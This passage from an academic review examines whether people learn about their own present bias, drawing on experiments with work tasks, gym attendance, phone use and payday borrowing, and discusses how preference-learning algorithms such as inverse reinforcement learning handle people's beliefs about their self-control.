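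Both new forecasts were still about ten points too high, but correct reasoning from the original forecast would have left almost the same error. The same reasoning from the true figure of 43.5% would have given forecasts of 73% and 9%. In this sense, the remaining error came from participants' initial beliefs rather than from how they learned. Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann conclude in the published version (2022) that such updating would eliminate naivety in the long run. In their 2019 working paper, which gives these figures, they treat this as a conjecture that an experiment with more rounds could test.

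### What participants learned

Participants' forecasts of high effort fell by ten percentage points between the first work date and the second, but so did the share who put in high effort. The gap between forecast and actual effort therefore barely changed, from 10.3 points to 10.2. The average forecast for the second date, 53.7%, was almost exactly the share of people who had put in high effort on the first, as if participants expected to repeat what they had just done.

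They also wanted to do less by then, perhaps because the work had become tiresome. But this does not explain the second gap, because participants made the second forecast already knowing that they wanted to do less. On the first date, the share who put in high effort was 16.6 percentage points below the share who had committed to it, and participants had anticipated 6.3 points of this shortfall. On the second date, the shortfall was 14.8 points, and they had anticipated 4.6. The difference is too small to mean much, but it does not suggest that participants had become more aware of their present bias on average.

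They did get better at telling which of them would work hard. The next table shows their forecasts for the second date, grouped by what they did on the first. It leaves out 16 people who had assigned zero probability to what they then did on the first date, because Bayes' rule does not apply to them.

| | Fell short on the first date | High effort on the first date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast before the first date | 37.3% | 79.4% |
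| Forecast after the first date | 17.8% | 83.8% |
| Bayesian benchmark | 13.1% | 85.1% |
| Put in high effort on the second date | 7.4% | 75.3% |

The people who fell short had been less confident than the others before the first date, so they must have known something about themselves from the start. Their forecasts were 30 points too high before that date and 10 points too high after it. Those who put in high effort became slightly more confident, and their error grew from about 4 points to about 9. Their gain in confidence is consistent with good reasoning, since a success is evidence of self-control, but it means a single round of experience can make an optimistic person's forecast worse.

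Of the 16 excluded people, 11 had forecast with certainty that they would put in high effort on the first date, and then did not. Their average forecast for the second date fell from 96.4% to 27.4%. They cannot have been completely certain of how they would behave, or the evidence would not have changed their forecasts. But they may still have been certain of their self-control, and decided that the slider task was worse than they had thought.

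Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann argue that participants learned about their present bias and not only about the task. Among people who had made the same commitment choice, those who went on to put in high effort on the first date had given forecasts only about 7 points higher than those who did not. Before the second date, the difference was 20 points. Participants had therefore become better at predicting whether they would do what they wanted. But they could have improved by learning how much free time they had on a working day, which also affects whether people carry out their plans.

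### A change of task

On the second work date, 80 of the 168 participants, chosen at random, switched from the sliders to counting the zeros in tables of ones and zeros. Their average forecast fell by 5.7 points, from 58.3% to 52.6%, while the average for those who stayed with the sliders fell by 6.5 points, from 63.2% to 56.7%. If people had blamed a poor first result on the sliders, those who switched should have regained some of their optimism. The two groups came about equally close to the Bayesian benchmark.

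This result counts against the idea that people always return to their old optimism when the activity changes. However, the two tasks were similar. Both were dull computer work for the same pay, and everyone had practised both beforehand. Someone who blamed their first result on dull computer work in general would have lowered their forecast for either task. A new diet or a new job gives people more reason to think things will be different.

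Participants easily applied the lesson to another task, which makes their initial optimism harder to understand. They were about 24 on average, and most must have put off plenty of dull work before. If people can apply what they learn from sliders to counting zeros, they should also have been able to apply what they had learned from homework and exam revision to sliders.

The experiment may have removed whatever keeps people from learning in ordinary life. The researchers asked for the new forecast two days after the work, so participants had little time to forget what they had done. They also made everyone log on and actively decide to stop, even those who did no work, so nobody could say they had missed the session. And they asked directly for a new forecast, which participants might not otherwise have thought to make. Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann think the two main remaining explanations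 of lasting naivety are biased memory and blaming failures on other things.

### Learning that people do not expect

The participants did not foresee how much they would learn from the first work date. At the start, each had given probabilities for all four combinations of high and low effort on the two dates. Suppose someone gave 40% to high effort on both dates and 20% to each of the other combinations. Their forecast of high effort on the second date was then 60%. If they put in low effort on the first date, only two combinations would remain, each equally likely, so they expected their forecast to fall to 50%.

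The researchers made the same calculation for every participant and compared the result with the person's later forecast. Those who fell short had, on average, expected to lower their forecast from 37.3% to 29.6%, but they lowered it to 17.8%. The new forecasts raised participants' chances of winning the €3 prize by 4.8 percentage points, eight times the 0.6 points that their original answers implied.

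Researchers still cite the gym contracts that DellaVigna and Malmendier studied in 2006 as evidence of naivety. Overestimating one's attendance is not by itself a reason to sign a long contract, because someone who expected to find out soon how often they go could begin by paying for each visit. Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann suggest that people may skip this trial because they don't expect it to teach them much.

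The same mistake would weaken Bénabou and Tirole's personal rules, such as "never skip a day". The participants thought that falling short once did little to predict what they would do a week later, but only 9% of those who fell short the first time put in high effort the second. People who see so little connection between one occasion and the next have little reason to treat a lapse as a precedent.

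### A month at the gym

Acland and Levy followed forecasts over a longer period in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*. In 2008 they recruited 120 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, who did not go to the gym regularly. Near the start of the autumn semester, they asked each person how often they would go during several later weeks if paid between $1 and $7 per visit. A month later, they asked about the same weeks again. During that month, one group could earn $100 by going twice a week, while a control group earned nothing for going.

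The initial forecasts were 2.5 to 5.5 times actual attendance. A month later, both groups had lowered their forecasts, but these were still two to four times too high. Participants also placed little value on the payments as a way to make themselves go, which suggests they did not expect much of a self-control problem.

The forecasts may have fallen for reasons that had little to do with self-control. Acland and Levy point out that people made their first forecasts at the beginning of the semester and may have underestimated how busy they would become. By the second forecast they had a better idea. This could explain the drop, but it less easily explains why the forecasts were still so high a month into the semester.

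People who could earn $100 for going regularly also lowered their forecasts that month, but by 0.42 visits a week less than the control group. Acland and Levy attribute the difference to a small habit that the paid visits had created and that people had not foreseen. A change in someone's forecast can therefore combine what they have learned about their self-control, their timetable and their tastes, and the average change does not show how much each contributed.

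### Forecasts of phone use

Most people have years of experience with their phones, and a phone can record exactly how they use it. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults through online advertisements and tracked their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers in the spring and summer of 2020. In three surveys, each three weeks apart, participants saw how many minutes a day they had recently spent on these apps, then predicted their daily use over the next three weeks. A forecast within 15 minutes of their actual daily use could earn them $1 or $5.

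Use was fairly steady, so participants could have forecast well by repeating the number they had just seen. Those who received no incentive or tool to reduce their use underestimated it by an average of 6.1 minutes a day, or about 4%. Their forecasts were too low on every survey. The larger reward made individual forecasts slightly more accurate but did not change the average forecast. Forgetting cannot explain the error, because participants had just seen their actual past use. They seem to have expected their use to be a little lower over the next three weeks than over the last three.

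The error, 6.1 minutes a day, was small compared with participants' self-control problem. Allcott and colleagues gave other participants an app that let them set daily limits on their phone use. The app reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day in the first three weeks. If the limits removed all the extra use that present bias causes, participants had failed to foresee about a quarter of it. The share they missed was probably smaller, because many people overrode their limits, so the limits removed only part of the extra use.

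This is much more awareness than researchers have found elsewhere. Carrera and colleagues' gym members were aware of about 30% of their present bias, and by one of Augenblick and Rabin's estimates, people doing transcription tasks understood only 9–18% of theirs. The comparison is rough because the studies use different models, but it suggests that people can become fairly realistic about a habit they practise every day and can see measured. But being realistic did not give the phone users much self-control. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of their use of these apps. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) tell policymakers that digital addiction drives about one third of social media use.

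The phone users were also good at predicting how they would respond to an incentive. The researchers offered some of them $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks, paid afterwards because it depended on their average for the whole period. Participants predicted that the offer would reduce their use by 52 minutes a day, and it reduced it by 56. People who underestimate their present bias should overestimate how much a delayed reward will affect them, like the student who overestimated their response to a later penalty. The phone users didn't, which fits the finding that they were only slightly naive. The offer was made only once, so this result can't show whether people's predictions about incentives improve with practice.

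The pandemic may have affected the forecasts. In the first survey, 88% of participants said it had increased their phone use. Someone who expected life to return to normal soon would have forecast less use than before, whatever they believed about their self-control. They would have had to make this mistake on three surveys in six weeks, which was possible in the spring of 2020 but less likely in an ordinary year.

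### Why the studies disagree

In these studies, people with more experience did not forecast more accurately. After a single work date, the Munich participants' forecasts were about 1.2 times as high as their actual performance. Carrera and colleagues' gym members had belonged to their gym for almost three years on average, and their forecasts were about 1.6 times as high as their actual attendance. The comparison is inexact because the studies used different units.

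The gym members may have learned less because nobody had regularly asked them to look back. Either postponed reflection or selective forgetting could then explain the difference, since the Munich researchers prevented both. The phone study also prevented both, with a reminder before every forecast, and found only a small error. But showing the gym members a graph of their past visits had no detectable effect on their forecasts. People may learn more easily from a record of an activity like phone use, which hardly varies over three weeks, than from a record of gym visits, where they can find a special reason for each absence.

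The way researchers ask for forecasts also matters. Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann asked for probabilities, while Augenblick and Rabin asked for a number of tasks. Someone who thinks they will probably do 30 tasks but might do none may answer "30", which leaves out their doubt about their self-control. Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann suggest that this difference may be why their participants appeared less naive than Augenblick and Rabin's.

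Even so, Augenblick and Rabin's low estimate makes fast learning unlikely. Their participants worked on similar tasks for seven weeks. If awareness had risen steadily from nothing to complete over that time, it would have averaged around 50% rather than the estimated 9–18%. But an average cannot show whether awareness rose a little towards the end.

Field studies may miss the people who have learned the most. Someone who realises that they hardly ever go to the gym can cancel their membership before researchers recruit members. The remaining members will include regular visitors, who have little to learn, and people who still expect to start going soon. Long-standing members could therefore look naive even if many people do learn. Acland and Levy excluded regular gym-goers, who would probably have made better forecasts. Allcott and colleagues excluded people who already used another app to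 limit their phone use, about 5% of those who completed the first survey. These people had presumably noticed that they needed help.

Selection can also make people look better at forecasting than they are. In the phone study, the researchers dropped many people, for reasons such as failing to answer text messages, before assigning the rest an incentive, a limit or neither. About 94% of those who remained completed the study. People who reliably answer surveys may also be unusually good at carrying out their plans. The Munich experiment lost only three people after the first session, because anyone who missed a session lost all their pay. Drop-out is therefore unlikely to explain its results, although its volunteers may still have been unusual.

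The best evidence that people learn something useful outside such short experiments comes from Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan's study of data-entry workers. Within two months, the workers' choices of contract came to reflect their self-control problems. Each time they set themselves a target, they learned whether they had met it, and they lost money if they hadn't. Few gym members or phone users get such clear feedback with a financial penalty attached. But the researchers observed the workers' choices of contract, not their forecasts, so the forecast gap may not have shrunk.

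Optimism about free time could explain part of the gap in all the studies that asked for forecasts. The Munich researchers spread the work over several days and avoided a day when Germany was playing in the football World Cup, so that a single distraction would not affect everyone. These precautions do not help if most people overestimate how much free time they will have next week. But if people make that mistake every week, it also needs explaining, because experience should correct it just as it should correct a mistaken belief about self-control.

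*Choice Misprediction* (Koepcke, 2022) is a registered plan for an experiment that would separate some of these errors. It adapts Augenblick and Rabin's design to five sessions a few days apart, with 100 to 120 participants. They would transcribe sentences of 21, 28 or 35 characters, without knowing the length in advance. They would forecast how many tasks they will choose at each length, and separately estimate how likely each length is. This would distinguish people who misjudge only the task, by getting the lengths wrong, from people who mispredict their own behaviour even when the length is given.

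From the third session on, participants also learn how accurate earlier forecasts were. Half first see their own accuracy and half see the group's average, and in the next session they swap. Koepcke could therefore test whether people learn more from their own errors or from other people's, a question that Carrera and colleagues' results left open. The registration was last updated in December 2022 and lists no results.

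Five sessions would still be few compared with a habit of many years. A longer version could also randomize whether people see their record and how long they wait before making a new forecast. Improvement only after a short wait would suggest that people were relying on memory, while improvement whenever someone asked for a forecast would suggest that they had put off thinking about their behavior until asked. Neither result would show what people had come to believe about their self-control. Experienced payday borrowers, for example, may predict their borrowing well only because they have misjudged how much they need the money.

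## Whether accurate forecasts show that people know their bias

The fullest evidence on experienced people who forecast their own behaviour well comes from payday loans, small loans due on the borrower's next payday. A typical two-week loan costs $15 per $100 borrowed, or 391% a year. Many people borrow again soon after repaying the last loan, so they get frequent and expensive evidence about their own behaviour.

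### Borrowers who forecast correctly

Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, surveyed customers at 41 of a large lender's stores in Indiana between January and March 2019. They analysed the answers of 1,205 people, who on average had borrowed $373 and earned about $34,000 a year. Each person estimated the probability that they would take out another payday loan, from any lender, in the next eight weeks. The researchers then checked a state database in which lenders must record every loan. Like the gym researchers, they didn't pay for accurate forecasts, so that nobody could use a forecast to put pressure on themselves.

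On average, borrowers forecast a 70% chance of borrowing again. Among those who received no reward for staying out of debt, 74% did. The researchers divided borrowers into four roughly equal groups by how many loans they had taken from this lender in the past six months. People with three loans or fewer underestimated their chance of borrowing again by 20 percentage points, while the other three groups were right on average. Allcott and colleagues report the same pattern in the 2022 published version. The groups differed mainly in their forecasts, since the experienced borrowers gave higher ones but borrowed again about as often as the others.

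Few experts expected this. Before releasing the results, the researchers told 103 economists, regulators and other experts that about 70% of borrowers would borrow again, and asked them what borrowers themselves would predict. The experts' average guess was 40%.

The sample may have been unusual, because only about 9% of the customers who took out loans on survey days gave usable answers. Including people who had failed the attention and consistency checks made little difference, but we don't know how well customers who never took the survey would have forecast. The average error could also be zero because optimists and pessimists cancel each other out. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the experienced borrowers were all sophisticated, but this conclusion depends on assuming that nobody overestimates their own present bias. Ali's pessimists do overestimate it, and bind themselves for fear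 of lapses they wouldn't have.

### What borrowers would pay to stay out of debt

A person who borrows often and expects to may have no self-control problem. To find out whether borrowers wanted to behave differently, the researchers offered some of them $100, payable about 12 weeks after the survey, if they took no payday loan for eight weeks. All the borrowers said how this offer would change their chance of borrowing, and chose between the offer and various guaranteed sums.

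On average, borrowers thought the offer would reduce their chance of borrowing from 70% to 50%. By the method Carrera and colleagues used at the gym, someone who foresaw no self-control problem should value the offer at about $40, which is $30 for the 30% chance of earning the $100 anyway plus about half of $20 for the other 20 percentage points. Borrowers valued it at $52. They also disliked risk, valuing a 50% chance of $100 at only $42, so if they foresaw no self-control problem, they should have valued the offer at less than $40. Separately, 90% said they would like at least some extra motivation to avoid payday debt.

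As with the gym members, the additional amount, here $12, is roughly 1 − β̂ times the full value of the change in behaviour. The value of avoiding a loan is its later cost: the $427 that the average borrower owed, including fees, plus on average half of the lost reward, or $477 in all. Borrowers expected to avoid 0.2 loans each, so

(1 − β̂) × $477 × 0.2 = $12,

which gives a β̂ of about 0.87.

The estimate of β comes from the error in the forecasts. Borrowers thought that $100 would change their chance of borrowing by 20 points, so their error of 4 points was equivalent to $20. They behaved as if a debt of $427 mattered only as much as they had expected a debt of $407 to matter. The ratio of β to β̂ is therefore 407/427, or about 0.95, which puts β at 0.83. Fully accounting for borrowers' risk aversion gives 0.76 for β̂ and 0.74 for β. By either estimate, borrowers knew that they were present-biased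 and underestimated the bias only slightly.

These figures depend on what borrowers said about the effect of the $100. If they had really expected only half the effect they reported, the lower estimate of β̂ would fall from 0.76 to 0.54. The researchers think 0.54 is too low compared with estimates from other activities, and take this as a sign that the reports were honest.

### Learning or selection

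The researchers estimated present bias (β) and people's beliefs about it (β̂) separately for experienced and inexperienced borrowers. The two groups are made up of different people, so comparing them does not show how anyone's beliefs changed.

| | β | β̂ |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring dislike of risk: up to three recent loans | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Ignoring dislike of risk: four or more | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Allowing for dislike of risk: up to three recent loans | 0.70 | 0.78 |
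| Allowing for dislike of risk: four or more | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Selection alone could produce the upper half of this table. Suppose that half of new borrowers have a β of 0.60 but believe it is 0.98, while the other half have a β of 0.86 and know it. The average β is then 0.73 and the average belief is 0.92, as in the first row. If the naive half stop borrowing after a few loans, those who remain will have the values in the second row, even though nobody has learned anything about their present bias.

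Allcott and colleagues mention this possibility, which they take from Laibson. People with a low β may notice that payday loans leave them worse off and stop borrowing without working out why. But the researchers also note that selection could work in the other direction. Naive people put off repaying, so they should take out more loans and make up a larger share of the experienced group. In that case, people must learn even more than the comparison suggests.

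The measure of experience is also crude. Someone who borrowed constantly two years ago and has just returned counts as inexperienced, which would make experienced and inexperienced borrowers look more alike than they are. Following the same borrowers from their first loan, including those who stop, would largely remove these problems.

### Which estimate moved

Allcott and colleagues think borrowers probably learn because the stakes are high, the feedback is clear and the decision comes up repeatedly. They don't claim to know whether borrowers learn about their present bias or about the true cost of repaying a loan. But they call the experienced borrowers "fully sophisticated", and one of their policy simulations assumes that β̂ falls to β after a few loans.

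Heidhues and colleagues dispute this reading. If people learned their present bias, β̂ should fall from 0.92 to the newcomers' β of 0.73, and β should stay at 0.73. In their misattribution model, borrowers keep a β̂ of 0.92 and decide that they need the money more than they thought, so measured β should rise to 0.92 although the true β hasn't changed. The actual figure for both is 0.86, which they argue is much closer to the misattribution model's prediction.

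The table supports them only in part. The higher β accounts for 0.13 of the initial gap of 0.19, and the lower β̂ accounts for the other 0.06. Fixed beliefs can't explain the lower β̂, so some borrowers must have become more realistic, or the groups must have differed from the start. The estimates are also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the newcomers' β of 0.54 to 0.85.

The lower half of the table barely distinguishes between the two predictions, because β is only 0.05 higher in the experienced group and β̂ only 0.03 lower. Heidhues and colleagues use the upper half because the people in their model are indifferent to risk in the relevant sense. The real borrowers disliked risk, although the payday loan researchers suspect that the coin-flip question exaggerated how much.

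Even a large rise in measured β would not show that borrowers had deceived themselves. New borrowers may have known their present bias but underestimated how hard it would be to repay. In the upper half of the table, their β is 0.79 times their β̂. The researchers would have obtained the same ratio from people who knew their β but expected repaying to be 21% less painful than it was. As these people learned how painful repaying is, their forecasts would improve and their measured β would rise to β̂, just as in the misattribution model. But they would end up understanding both their finances and their self-control, which the borrowers in that model would misjudge.

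In the payday loan study's simulations, banning the loans makes borrowers worse off, largely because borrowers are nearly sophisticated and the loans meet real needs. If experienced borrowers have come to exaggerate those needs, they borrow more than a sophisticated person with the same β would, and the simulations overstate how good the loans are for them.

### An incentive that hardly worked

Heidhues and colleagues also point out that borrowers overestimated how much the $100 offer would reduce their chance of borrowing. Borrowers expected a reduction of 20 percentage points, but the actual reduction was about 4. The misattribution model predicts an error in this direction.

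But the estimated naivety would explain only a small part of this error. In the simplest version of the model, new borrowers should overestimate their response by about 26% (0.92/0.73), whereas borrowers overestimated it by a factor of more than five. Other versions of the model can give larger errors, but the error probably had another cause as well.

Allcott and colleagues suspect that borrowers forgot about the offer. Despite two reminders, borrowers claimed only 44% of the $100 gift cards, compared with 76% of the $10 cards for taking part. Borrowers may also have had little idea how they respond to prices, because nearly all payday lenders in Indiana charge the legal maximum. Or they may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

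The errors also vary with experience in a way that the misattribution model does not predict. Borrowers who received the offer underestimated their borrowing by about 20 points on average, regardless of experience. New borrowers underestimated their borrowing by about as much without the offer, so they must have predicted its effect about correctly. Experienced borrowers forecast accurately without the offer, so they overestimated its effect by about 20 points. The misattribution model predicts that both groups should overestimate the effect, and Heidhues and colleagues say that both did. The groups were small enough that chance could have affected these results, and new borrowers may have predicted a modest effect because they already expected to borrow less.

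The result does show that experienced borrowers did not base their forecasts only on their past behaviour. Someone who did that would have predicted no effect, which would have been nearly correct.

### Self-knowledge in other tasks

If people learned their β from borrowing, homework and diets, they should be able to use it on a new task. Yet the participants in Fedyk's experiment expected present bias in other people but not in themselves.

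People who made the largest exception for themselves also tended to be more optimistic about their own enjoyment of the task, or their own free time, than about other people's. Some apparent naivety about β may therefore be a mistake about the task or the week ahead, much as the payday borrowers may have misjudged the cost of repaying.

The unfamiliar task cannot fully explain the exception. In an earlier version of the paper, Fedyk reports a classroom survey about handing in an assignment, which students have done many times. The students overestimated how early they would hand it in, but judged their classmates much more accurately.

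*Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money* (Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) found much more self-knowledge. Participants worked online for three consecutive days, copying strings of characters for 1 to 9 pence per job, and each job took more typing than the last. They chose how many jobs to do that day and on later days, and predicted some of their later choices. Everyone received their pay on the third evening. This design let the researchers compare choices about immediate work with choices about later work, and choices made on the day of payment with choices made before it. In earlier experiments, researchers had paid people only after all the work was over, so they had to assume that β was the same for effort and money.

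For effort, β was between 0.70 and 0.79, depending on the estimation method, and β̂ was between 0.80 and 0.88. In the final sample of 80 people, the predicted and actual effects of immediacy did not differ by a statistically significant amount, so these participants may have been fully aware of their present bias. For money, β was close to 1 on average, but people varied widely, with 41 putting more weight on immediate money and 39 putting less.

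These participants predicted only a day or two ahead, after finishing that day's typing. They had just felt what the work was like, which may have made them more realistic than Fedyk's participants. Experiments that rely on the assumption that β is the same for effort and money may also make people look more self-aware than they are. When Cerrone and colleagues reanalysed their data on this assumption, their estimates of β and β̂ moved closer together.

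People whose choices showed more present bias about effort also tended to show more about money, with a rank correlation of 0.75. The rank correlation between their beliefs about their bias in the two areas was only 0.37. People may have learned about each activity separately without ever coming to see themselves as present-biased in general. But the measures of beliefs used half as many decision screens as the measures of choices, so noisier measurement could also explain the weaker correlation.

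### What a change of mind can show

Many estimates of β are based on people choosing in advance how much to do, then choosing to do less when the time comes. Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, warn that this change is weaker evidence of present bias than it seems, because people usually learn something between the two choices.

Suppose a worker with no present bias has to divide a job between Monday and Tuesday, and the burden of each day's work rises with the square of the amount done. On Sunday the two days look equally busy, so the worker plans to do half the job on each. On Monday the worker learns whether work on Tuesday will be 0.4 or 1.6 times as burdensome as on Monday, with both equally likely.

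| | Share of the job done on Monday |
|---|---|
| Sunday's plan | 50% |
| If Tuesday will be quiet | 29% |
| If Tuesday will be busy | 62% |
| Average | 45% |

The worker's expectations on Sunday were correct, yet on average they do less on Monday than they planned. A researcher who ignored the news about Tuesday would think the worker was putting work off and would estimate the worker's β at about 0.82. The formula that Strack and Taubinsky derive for this kind of choice adds the effect of news to the logarithm of β, so a researcher can learn only their sum from the average choice.

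New information could not explain the worker's reversal if they preferred 45% to 50% every Monday, whatever they had learned about Tuesday, because they should then have preferred 45% on Sunday too. Strack and Taubinsky prove that, when people have a single best option and like other options less the further those are from it, only such a complete reversal is inconsistent with stable preferences. Complete reversals are rare in practice, and the example is not one, because the worker does more than they planned half the time.

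Asking the worker for a price can solve the problem. Suppose they say how much they would pay to do 45% of the job on Monday instead of 50%. If money is equally valuable to them whatever the news, the amount they name on Sunday should equal the average of the amounts they would name on Monday, because good and bad news cancel out. A higher average on Monday would be evidence of present bias. Cerrone and colleagues say their experiment uses this idea, since participants chose how much to work at several wages.

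The payday researchers measured how much borrowers valued the $100 offer, but only in advance. That valuation therefore helps to measure β̂, but their estimate of β still depends on forecast errors, the subject of the dispute.

Researchers cannot safely infer β from the timing of choices either. Allcott and colleagues describe a study by Skiba and Tobacman of people who paid fees on a payday loan for a long time and then defaulted. A sophisticated borrower would have defaulted sooner and saved the fees, so Skiba and Tobacman took the delay as a sign of naivety. But Heidhues and Strack later showed that, given some pattern of financial shocks, a person with no present bias could produce any observed timing of choices. Such a person might keep renewing a loan in the hope of an unusually good month, then default when it didn't come.

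### Tests that would separate the explanations

A new incentive would be a better test if people could not forget it and if some received the money immediately and others later. The student in the party example overestimated the effect of a penalty payable later. They would correctly predict the effect of the same penalty if they had to pay it at the door, because β does not discount immediate costs. People who have learned their β should therefore predict the effects of both immediate and delayed incentives correctly, while people who have explained away their lapses should overestimate only the effect of delayed ones. Forgetfulness, or a wish to please the researchers, could inflate predictions about both.

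A lender could run this test by paying some borrowers at the counter on the day they repay without borrowing again, and paying others some weeks later. The lender should repeat the offer, since people might misjudge any incentive the first time. Experienced people do not always overestimate their response to a delayed reward. The phone users in Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's study predicted theirs almost exactly.

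Giving people a new task can show whether they have learned something about themselves that applies elsewhere. The Munich participants who changed tasks forecast about as well as the rest, but their two tasks were very similar. A study could instead ask payday borrowers to forecast how much dull typing they would do, once before they had much experience of borrowing and again a year later. Their typing forecasts should become more realistic if borrowing had taught them their β, but stay the same if it had taught them only about their finances or given them an excuse.

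One failure to transfer the lesson to a new activity would not settle whether people know their bias, because their present bias may differ between activities, as it did for effort and money in Cerrone and colleagues' experiment. A borrower could therefore be right about debt and wrong about typing. Heidhues and colleagues reply that such a person should still learn their average β. They might then be too optimistic about one new task and too pessimistic about another, but should not be too optimistic about new tasks in general. Researchers would therefore need to test people on several tasks and look at the average error.

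In a new setting, the activity stays the same but the reasons for it change. For example, borrowers who know that their rent will fall in three months could predict how often they will borrow afterwards. Those who have learned both their needs and their β should be right on average. Those who only extrapolate from their habits should expect too little change, and those who have blamed their borrowing on the rent should expect too large a drop.

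## When a value learner can treat the belief as fixed

A value learner must assume something about β̂ whenever it interprets a forecast, a gym membership or any other choice that depends on what the person expects to do later. The simplest assumption is that β̂ stays constant, which lets the learner estimate a single β̂ from the whole record, along with β and the person's values. People sometimes revise their beliefs, so this assumption is an approximation that works only in some circumstances.

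### The case for a fixed belief

Treating the belief as fixed helps mainly because it leaves the learner fewer quantities to estimate. Even when the belief doesn't change, choices alone provide too little information. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025) prove in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that whatever β and δ an analyst assumes, some set of utilities will reproduce a sophisticated person's choices exactly. The analyst can do better by finding circumstances that change what an option will be worth later but not its immediate utility. Even then, the analyst can estimate the product of β and δ much more precisely than either factor, because lowering one affects choices in nearly the same way as lowering the other. The method also doesn't readily extend to naive people. Letting β̂ change every month would add many more unknowns.

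Assumptions about costs can also mislead the learner. *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2019) considers an analyst who knows only how likely a person is to finish a task on each day before a deadline. In one example, the person has no present bias, and the payoff from finishing is equally likely to take any value within a range. An analyst who also knows the mean and variance of the payoff but assumes another common distribution, such as a normal one, will estimate β between 0.56 and 0.82. Some of these wrong models fit almost perfectly. If the analyst could also adjust β̂ from day to day, more false explanations would fit.

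Treating β̂ as fixed is also reasonable when the learner observes a settled routine for a short time. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's phone users and Carrera and colleagues' gym members stayed too optimistic despite years of experience, and beliefs that change so slowly will hardly move in a month. The assumption is riskier for new activities, since the Munich participants revised their forecasts after a single work date.

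Small changes in β̂ cause only small errors in the learner's estimate of the benefit. Suppose that on each of 20 days, exercise has an immediate cost that is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $20, and a later benefit of $16. A person with β = 0.5 goes when the cost is below $8, which happens on 8 days on average. They expect to go when the cost is below β̂ × $16, so they forecast 16β̂ visits. If β̂ drops from 0.9 to 0.85, the forecast falls from 14.4 visits to 13.6. A learner that still assumes β̂ is 0.9 will then estimate the benefit at about $15.10, which is only 6% too low.

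Some choices don't depend on β̂. On the day itself, this person goes if the cost is below $8, whatever they believe about their future self-control. But as with the task in the first section, these choices reveal only the product of β and the benefit.

The learner could separate β from the benefit if the person also made binding choices about single days in advance. On Sunday, they would agree to go on Wednesday at any cost up to $16, because the cost and the benefit would both lie in the future. On Wednesday, they would accept a cost of at most $8. The two limits give a β of 0.5 and a benefit of $16. β̂ doesn't matter here because a binding choice leaves the person nothing to decide later.

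People seldom make such choices outside experiments. They more often buy memberships, set deadlines or put things off, and these choices do depend on β̂. Abbring and colleagues suggest that analysts could learn more from people's willingness to restrict their own future options, but that willingness also depends on how much self-control people expect to have.

### How existing methods treat the belief

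Most value learners avoid the problem by assuming that people have no present bias. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods from economics and machine learning for inferring preferences from sequences of choices. The standard framework in both fields uses a single exponential discount factor, which implies that people keep to their plans unless they learn something new. That assumption is harmless for some purposes. For example, the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, and a driver choosing between a fast road and a scenic one has little need to predict their own self-control.

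*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) was an early exception. It simulated people walking through a small town to find lunch. Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and gives in to temptation when she gets close. Beth has similar tastes but foresees the temptation and takes a longer route. Both discount the future hyperbolically, but Alice is naive and Beth is sophisticated.

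The learner uses Bayes' rule to infer from the route how much the person likes each restaurant, how strongly they discount, how randomly they act and which places they believe are open. It also infers whether the person discounts at all and, if so, whether they are naive or sophisticated. In one test, the simulated person ate at a doughnut shop twice and at the café once. The learner assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café. A learner that did not model present bias inferred that they preferred doughnuts and could explain the café visit only as random error.

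Evans and colleagues also asked 50 people to judge the same three episodes, and 54% thought the person preferred the café. The researchers take this as support for their approach, but the margin of error was 7 percentage points, so people may have been evenly split. Larger groups judging single episodes gave clearer support, since they most often explained the routes by temptation when they knew the person liked the café and had accurate information.

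This method assumes that each person is either fully naive or fully sophisticated and stays that way across all episodes. Suppose someone walks like Alice in January, learns from the experience, and walks like Beth in June. If the learner classifies her as naive, it has to attribute the June detour to random error or to a mistaken belief that the noodle shop on that route was open, and if it classifies her as sophisticated, it will treat her January route as an error.

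*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), by Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, points out that this and similar work assumes "the human policy to be fixed over time". Their own model allows for people who are still learning what they like, such as a film viewer trying out different genres, but it assumes that their choices approach the best ones available. Someone who learns that they are present-biased may still go to the gym on only 8 days out of 20, so a value learner can't conclude from a person's steady routine that it is best for that person.

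A value learner could try to learn people's biases from data instead of having a programmer specify them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained neural networks to imitate simulated planners, including naive and sophisticated ones. This sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong bias, but the networks planned so imprecisely that their errors outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. The method also had to assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks.

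*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the most general theory. In its main example, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step later is 30. Rewards now, one step away and two steps away are weighted 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Before joining, the plan to join and exercise is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1. A naive person therefore joins and then goes home, while a sophisticated person doesn't join.

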